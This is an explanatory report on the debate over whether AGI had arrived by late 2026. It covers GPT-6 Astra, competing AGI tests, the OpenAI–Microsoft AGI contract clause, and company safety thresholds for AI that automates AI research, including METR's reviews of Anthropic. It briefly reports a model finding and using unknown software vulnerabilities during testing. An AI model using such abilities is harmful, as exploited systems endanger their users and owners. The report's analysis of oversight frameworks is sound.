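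No machine could meet that requirement, because a machine's mechanism always explains its behaviour, whether or not it is intelligent. A complete theory of the brain would explain our behaviour too, and we would not conclude that people are unintelligent. Vannacci also overstates how much engineers know. They can't work out how Claude adds 36 and 59 from the fact that it learned to predict text, and researchers found out only by tracing its internal features.

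The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the argument in a comment on Daily Nous. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing where a system came from affects how much we can infer from its behaviour. This is a good reason to demand more evidence from a language model than from a person, but it doesn't settle how much more. When another commenter asked whether any output could ever be enough, Maudlin answered "No, of course not" and cited the lookup table. But the lookup table is only one disqualifying mechanism, and its existence doesn't establish that language models share the defect.

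In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that benchmarks test narrow skills, that developers train models on material similar to the tests, and that people have weakened the meaning of AGI to fit the results. They also cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

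They present this as a difference in mechanism hidden behind similar outputs, but the researchers found it in the outputs, by including uncertain cases. The definition they quote from Legg and Hutter is also purely behavioural. Their evidence therefore supports wider testing more than looking inside the models. Part of their case is also out of date. They played down the models' mathematical results, partly because some of the solved problems were obscure. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. This is a prominent problem, and the previous best figure was 240.

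Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that the tiers depend on the construct validity of every test in them, and that adding a harder tier can't fix a test that lacks it. This objection weakens the inference from olympiad medals to general competence but doesn't cancel the evidence, since success on many dissimilar tasks is harder to attribute to a flaw in any one test.

A few replies dealt more with how the question was framed than with whether AGI had arrived. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes what intelligence is from how anyone could tell that a system has it. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The two terms can carry different expectations. Someone might accept that a chatbot has a general kind of intelligence and still deny that it is the machine researchers and investors have been predicting.

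### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's written announcement in September called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but did not call it AGI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further at the press briefing. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

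Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was less cautious. He posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had co-written the reply to the *Nature* comment, answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agreed that AGI had arrived but thought Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement.

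Other specialists disagreed with Brockman for different reasons. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation, said that no definition was stable enough to judge whether AGI had arrived. Testers could check Walsh's prediction, but Johnson's objection would remain even if Astra passed every test he could think of.

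In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) considered Astra a genuine advance and welcomed signs that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, but said the key question was how robust this ability is. Without knowing how the system works, he was less sure what it could and couldn't do. He treats mechanism as evidence about performance on untried tasks, a more modest role than Vannacci gives it.

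It is also unclear why this model in particular should mark the arrival of AGI. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on a broad index of tests, the same as OpenAI's previous model and 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra was slightly ahead on Epoch AI's index, with 166 to Fable's 164. If Astra was AGI because of its general ability, the case for Fable 5.1 was nearly as strong, but nobody had said that Fable 5.1 began an era of AGI.

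### What the proposed tests returned

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It noted that neither executive had specified a definition, test or threshold. It found strong results on several benchmarks, including 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on tasks that involve operating a computer. It found no direct results for other proposed tests. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

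The comparison also raises the question of which system a claim is about. Within days of the executives' statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it. The proof had not been independently checked when the AGI Society wrote. If the proof holds up, it will show what OpenAI can build, but it can't count as Astra's discovery.

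OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company's GDPval test compares AI output with professionals' work in many occupations, but it published no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). Its president therefore announced an AGI era without the most relevant evidence under the company's own definition. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that Astra is "autonomous". The model could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, but for an 80% success rate the length fell to 70 minutes.

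The AGI Society also included ten tasks from a bet that Marcus made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Seven tasks are demanding but ordinary in kind:

- following the plot of a new film;
- answering questions about a new novel;
- writing short biographies without inventing facts;
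- learning a new video game within hours;
- writing legal briefs without inventing cases;
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The other three are a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did all seven ordinary tasks would still need one of these three to reach eight. Almost every human would fail this test, which supports Forrester's complaint that some of the tasks describe superintelligence more than AGI. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof to the last of the seven, but no published result covers all ten tasks.

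Public forecasting questions have criteria fixed in advance, so the standard can't be changed later. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks when a single system will do four things: pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, average 90% on a large exam in many subjects, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems. OpenAI's announcement included neither a two-hour Turing test nor a robot assembling a car. The drawback of fixed criteria is that one item can decide the answer, so a model that outperformed every professor and programmer would still fail if it had no robot to assemble the car.

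Two founders of DeepMind use other standards. Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he expects it within two to three years and has proposed a test: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The cut-off date is a good safeguard against the answer appearing in the training data. But the test evaluates a training method more than any existing product, since Astra was trained on a century of later physics. A system might also fail because so little text survives from before 1911. Success would belong in the superhuman tier of the *Nature* comment, because only one person is known to have completed the theory unaided.

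Shane Legg sets a lower bar with "Minimal AGI", which follows his older standard of what people can typically do. In late November, he gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). That estimate implies that he did not think Astra had already met the standard.

| Standard | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
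| First two tiers of the *Nature* comment | Yes | Earlier models had already met them |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people | Not yet | Success at one kind of game is too narrow |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Not yet | He still forecasts its arrival |
| OpenAI's charter | No answer | No GDPval result |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | No answer | No result covers all ten |
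| Metaculus question | No answer | No reported result for two of the four conditions |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | No answer | It requires a specially trained model |

The most common result is no answer. On most of these standards, the executives' claim was untested, which is different from being false.

### Why the verdicts differ

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that definitions of AGI naturally diverge as AGI gets closer. Two mountain peaks can look like one from far away, and similarly, the choice of definition made little practical difference while every AI system was weak. But the definitions always differed. Aguilera Briones cites a survey from about two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. A single system can now meet some definitions and miss others.

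In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) help explain why this happens. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. If machines gained abilities in the same combinations as people do, a single model would cross most of the thresholds at about the same time.

Irving's explanation implies that the disagreement should be temporary, because a system that keeps improving will eventually satisfy even the strictest definition, but this holds only if the definitions don't change. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks that AGI arrived with language models and that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence. In the same article, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, asks for a system that has read far less than we have and learns much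 better, which is more than most of the older definitions required.

People may also disagree because the term carries values. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, words from politics, art and morality that praise a thing as well as describe it. More evidence about what a system can do will not settle such a dispute, because the parties disagree about what is worth counting. Rebecca Johnson, for example, criticises OpenAI's charter by asking why work that markets pay for should define general intelligence when care and ethical judgement do not.

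This fits how the argument continued after Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. It also undermines 虎嗅网's inference from the continuing dispute that AGI can't have arrived, because people who disagree about the standard can keep disagreeing whatever the system does.

People's financial interests explain their verdicts less well than their definitions of AGI do. Nvidia profits from enthusiasm about AI, and Marcus has a bet on the outcome. But Agüera y Arcas, Hassabis and Legg all work for Google, and they reach different verdicts. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Still, an employer may well influence which definition a person publicises.

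Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for a threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because the effects depend on how organisations adopt the technology and rearrange their work around it. If they are right, a declaration of AGI should change very little.

The events of September broadly support this. Brockman said that no contract depended on the word. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American government's review of the model was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release. The economic evidence that 虎嗅网 collected is mixed. A European Central Bank survey found that firms using AI heavily were more likely to be hiring, while employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than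 expected. A San Francisco shop run by an AI lost $62,000 in its first four months, partly because it fell behind on the rent. None of this suggests that the economy crossed a threshold on a particular day.

Some effects don't depend on adoption, however. OpenAI placed Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, and during testing the model found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. One attacker could do serious damage with that ability even if no company had reorganised its work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong against AGI as a single economic milestone but much weaker against narrower thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI added safeguards because of the cybersecurity classification and set Astra to refuse requests to write working exploits.

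## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 on terms that would reduce its rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies added a profit test in 2023, gave outside experts a say in 2025, and replaced the arrangement with dates in April 2026. When Greg Brockman spoke of an AGI era that September, no contract still depended on the term.

| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have changed |
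|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft would get no licence to the AGI system |
| 2023 | Reportedly also the ability to earn investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | The board, using a method Microsoft approved | Microsoft's exclusive rights would end |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition that the announcement did not give | OpenAI, then a panel of experts | Microsoft would lose its share of revenue, its exclusivity and its access to research methods |
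| April 2026 | Not applicable | Nobody | Nothing |

### From a mission statement to a contract

OpenAI adopted its charter, which contains the definition based on "most economically valuable work", in April 2018. It was then a nonprofit and needed the definition only to explain what it was trying to build. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money. OpenAI said that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that the nonprofit would receive anything above that. A 2018 term sheet, which appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), had included a warning to investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

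Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, as OpenAI (2019) announced. It also became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but only for technology short of AGI. The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost exactly the charter's words.

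The clause was meant to keep one profit-driven company from having sole control of a world-changing technology, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that Microsoft probably found the clause easy to concede while AGI seemed remote.

The charter's wording left a lot undefined for a contract. Reuters questions whether anyone could measure such a system's performance before people put it to work, and points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. "Most" is also ambiguous. In an economy with 40 office workers earning $100,000 each and 60 manual workers earning $40,000 each, a system that outperforms all the office workers but none of the manual workers would cover about 63% of the wages but only 40% of the workers. It would count as AGI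 if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the final say on whether the company had reached AGI. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) quotes the company's explanation that an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's access to new systems without Microsoft's agreement.

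The board was less independent of Microsoft than this suggests. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he negotiated his return and discussed possible new directors with Microsoft's executives by text message. Court documents examined by GeekWire show that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and his chief technology officer turned candidates down, one of them with the words "Strong strong no". Microsoft could also veto changes to OpenAI's structure, because it had supplied 85% of the capital that limited partners put into the for-profit company.

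If the board had declared AGI and Microsoft had disagreed, the dispute could well have ended in court. American courts generally expect a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith. A judge might therefore have examined whether the board honestly and reasonably believed its claim, without deciding whether the claim was true.

Musk tried to bring the question to court from outside. In his first suit, in 2024, he described GPT-4 as the world's first AGI and objected that it was in Microsoft's hands. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the suit "frivolous". A later suit went to trial in 2026, but it concerned an alleged breach of charitable trust, and the judge therefore told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information. *OpenAI joins IPO race with confidential filing* reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late. Neither suit produced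 a ruling on what counts as AGI.

### The profit test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the companies amended the contract. They didn't publish the amendment, and accounts of it differ. The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the condition in that report supplements the charter's definition. The Information's later reporting, which The Decoder summarised in June 2025, instead describes a separate category called "Sufficient AGI". In this account, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its technology could generate those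 profits, of which Microsoft's share was then $92 billion. Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding this.

If the profit test was an extra requirement, it protected Microsoft by making AGI harder to declare. If "Sufficient AGI" was a separate route, it gave OpenAI a second way to end Microsoft's exclusive rights, although Microsoft had to approve the method, which limited how freely OpenAI could use this route.

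The profit test is a poor definition of intelligence. Suppose OpenAI builds a system that can do any office job, and three competitors release equally good ones a month later. Competition could push the price down to little more than the cost of running the system, and OpenAI might never earn $100 billion from it. But a narrow product can earn that much. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in net profit in 2024, mostly from advertising.

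The test would also have been hard to measure, because it reportedly concerned the *ability* to generate profits, not profits already earned and recorded in audited accounts. Somebody would have had to choose a period and forecast prices, costs and competition over it. Without a time limit, a product expected to earn $5 billion a year for 20 years would have met the $100 billion threshold. At the end of 2024 OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so a declaration before then would have rested on a projection. Any dispute over the projection would probably have turned into one over the method that Microsoft had to approve.

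The figure makes more sense as part of a bargain, since it came from the caps on investors' returns. Once OpenAI could pay its investors everything they were entitled to, they would lose much less if their special rights ended. That is a reasonable time to end a commercial arrangement, whether or not the technology is intelligent. But the capped payout would not have fully compensated Microsoft, which also earned money by selling computing power and OpenAI's models. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had written in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that the real money would come from its cloud business, Azure.

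### The "Five Levels" paper

By mid-2025 the two chief executives were publicly applying different standards. Altman suggested that AGI was close. Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be world economic growth of 10% a year. Each man's view suited his company, since OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

The contract may also have affected what OpenAI's researchers could publish. Wired reported in June 2025 that they had nearly released a paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", in 2024. Like DeepMind's levels, "Five Levels" graded systems on a scale rather than giving a single definition of AGI. Some of Wired's sources said that the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, and that colleagues had raised the Microsoft partnership as an obstacle to publication. OpenAI replied that the levels were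 an early attempt at terminology and that the document was not a scientific research paper. Wired also heard that the paper had fallen short of the company's technical standards.

These accounts come from unnamed people, and both reasons could be true, but the conflict they describe is plausible. If OpenAI had published five levels and then declared AGI with a system at the third, Microsoft's lawyers could have cited the two remaining levels to dispute the claim. Researchers want a definition precise enough for others to check, but a company that may want to invoke a contract has reason to keep the definition loose, at least until it knows which interpretation will help it.

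### A panel of experts

Microsoft used its veto over OpenAI's planned restructuring to press OpenAI to remove the clause. Negotiators discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have raised the threshold without making it clearer. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* kept the term AGI. OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

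The agreement also made the panel's verdict less important. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if they were AGI, and could now pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computation, so the contract also relied on a measure of inputs. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

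The panel's verdict still mattered mainly because OpenAI would pay Microsoft about 20% of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI's revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so a year's delay in the verdict would have been worth around $4 billion to Microsoft, and more as revenue grew.

The panel fixed one obvious fault: OpenAI had been judging a question in which it had a financial interest. The new terms also meant that a casual claim to have reached AGI could not by itself deprive Microsoft of anything. Altman made such a claim on a podcast in late 2025, when he said that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed.

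But the experts would still have had to decide what the definition meant. The announcement didn't specify how the companies would choose the experts, what evidence the panel would consider or whether either side could appeal. The choice of members could easily have decided the outcome. A panel of Eddy Keming Chen, François Chollet and Shane Legg ruling on GPT-6 Astra would probably vote two to one against AGI if they applied their own published standards. If Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived with earlier language models, replaced Chollet, the vote would go the other way. The contract's definition would constrain a real panel, but its members could still disagree about what a phrase like "most economically valuable work" covers.

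Courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" every day, as a defender of panels could point out, and lawyers can predict many of the results because thousands of earlier cases show how judges apply the words. But this panel would have had no earlier cases to follow, and perhaps only one to decide.

In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. They did not repeat the definition. If the definition still included the profit test, that test had lost its basis, because the caps on returns were gone and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the restructuring had given every shareholder ordinary stock.

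### Dates in place of AGI

Two months later the companies changed the terms. Under the new agreement, described in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030. These payments have a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

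The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the phrase about progress to mean that the clause had ended. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, adds that the panel has also been dropped and that OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI. The companies could still disagree about which revenue counts, but accountants can settle that without having to define intelligence.

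Microsoft lost its exclusivity and the chance of being paid until AGI arrived. In return, a declaration of AGI could no longer end the payments early. OpenAI lost that way of ending them but gained a cap on the total. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion, which at 20% corresponds to $190 billion of revenue, and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. PitchBook also calculates that OpenAI needs the cap for its business to start generating cash before its spending commitments peak.

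The change is some evidence that a vague trigger becomes a bigger problem as the event seems to get closer. In 2019 neither company had much reason to plan for an imminent declaration of AGI. By 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have had to guess whether a fifth of its revenue was about to stop going to Microsoft. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI no longer makes deals that stop at AGI, because he considers it a "near-term thing".

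Milestones can still work as contract triggers. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, in which investors cover part of an insurer's losses after a disaster. Disagreement over what one bond covered led to a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008. The market has since moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a named place. Buyers of biotech companies similarly promise extra payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. These triggers work because the event is easy to observe, and often because someone with no stake in the contract records it. The AGI milestone lacked both advantages, but a narrower one might have them.

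The charter's definition of AGI was never tested, because OpenAI never made a formal declaration that anyone could contest. The companies also had reasons to renegotiate other than the definition, including OpenAI's wish to sell through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI's other deals may still include AGI milestones. Reuters cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. The vagueness of the term matters less under that condition, because nobody will need to define AGI if OpenAI goes public first.

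Dates settle how to divide revenue, but they don't address the concern that produced the clause. If OpenAI builds an unmistakable AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for another four years. Other companies may get licences too, which makes control by a single company less likely. But OpenAI's nonprofit no longer has a contractual right to withhold the system from Microsoft because of what the system can do.

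## Company safety thresholds for AI that automates AI research

AI developers' safety policies set milestones for specific dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, regardless of whether a model counts as AGI. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own research.

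### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. To set one, the developer names a dangerous ability and explains how it could lead to a catastrophe. It then chooses tests as proxies for that ability, decides what result would count as crossing the threshold, and specifies the safeguards a model beyond it would need.

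AI research is unusual because the work itself is mostly harmless. But models could help build better models so quickly that other dangers, such as expert help with biological weapons, arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for assessing the automation of AI research before the automation of fields such as energy or robotics.

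According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's thresholds originally paired each level of ability with a set of safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold and had the stricter safeguards.

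Anthropic loosened this arrangement in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic also no longer names the deciding tests in advance, because it thinks AI is developing too fast to specify them in detail. Whether a model has crossed the threshold is therefore a matter of judgement, and crossing it doesn't automatically stop anything.

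### Three companies' definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and has two levels, High and Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI said it was still the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document on its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind sets out its thresholds in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version). All three companies describe both what a model can do and how fast AI progress has become.

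| Threshold | Ability of the model | Speed of AI progress | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | The company observes or expects twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, published risk reports |
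| OpenAI, High | Like giving every researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tighter security and a review of the safety case |

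Meeting either of Anthropic's conditions is enough to cross its threshold, and the same is true of OpenAI's Critical level. The conditions on ability are behavioural definitions, while those on speed concern effects on the world. None of the conditions involves a model's internal processes.

The conditions on speed differ a good deal. A developer whose rate of progress had doubled through automation would be past Anthropic's threshold but far short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold increase. Google DeepMind gives no number, and its wording covers only a speed-up that has already happened, whereas a forecast can be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold.

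*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has never explained how a "superhuman" research scientist would differ from current models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It adds that outside groups tested GPT-5.5's biological and cybersecurity abilities, but the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, lists no outside evaluator for self-improvement. This omission is serious because the threshold depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgement.

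### What it takes to double the rate of progress

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making in one year the progress that would otherwise take two. In its example, a developer triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to achieve this, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. The reasoning is easiest to follow with Anthropic's example:

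1. Training compute still triples each year, so better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81/3 = 27.
2. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, the developer has to fit three years of algorithmic progress into one.
3. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 3<sup>2</sup> = 9 times as fast.

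Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up was four to nine times at first and is perhaps ten times now, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

On the same assumptions, making researchers four times as productive would double algorithmic progress but raise the overall rate of progress by only half. This helps explain why Anthropic could report a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced earlier in 2026, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the model's system card, lists the gap between productivity and progress among Anthropic's reasons.

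The productivity figures are unreliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that Anthropic should either explain what its staff survey shows or stop publishing it, and says it would be better for a third party to do the interviews. METR (2026) tried to compare developers' speed with and without AI in a controlled experiment, but a growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. They may well have been the people AI helped most, so the experiment probably underestimated the speed-up. METR also couldn't reliably record the time spent on each task when developers had several AI agents running at once.

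### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Anthropic's February risk report relied on internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

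Even a clear acceleration may have causes other than AI automating research. Anthropic tracks its progress with an index called AECI, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the jump to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that the interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would have revealed sensitive research.

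In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. That month Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, doubling researchers' output is well short of what Cotra thinks is needed to double progress.

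Anthropic's August risk report again put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. "Less than two" was therefore accurate but misleading, because the uncertainty was far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

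METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, provided the most detailed evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

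METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

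METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and other causes for about 0.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The cause still needs separate evidence, because progress has sped up before without much automation. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index, which AECI is based on, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models emerged. METR's baseline starts at about the same time, so the new acceleration comes on top of that one.

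Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of this case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR saw the unredacted evidence, so its conclusion deserves more weight than the company's word alone.

Meanwhile Anthropic was revising its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions:

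- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- **2 November.** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November.** In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it declared the threshold met, on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

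The day before the last of these, Anthropic published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card's judgement concerns a single model, while the later statement concerns the company's future progress.

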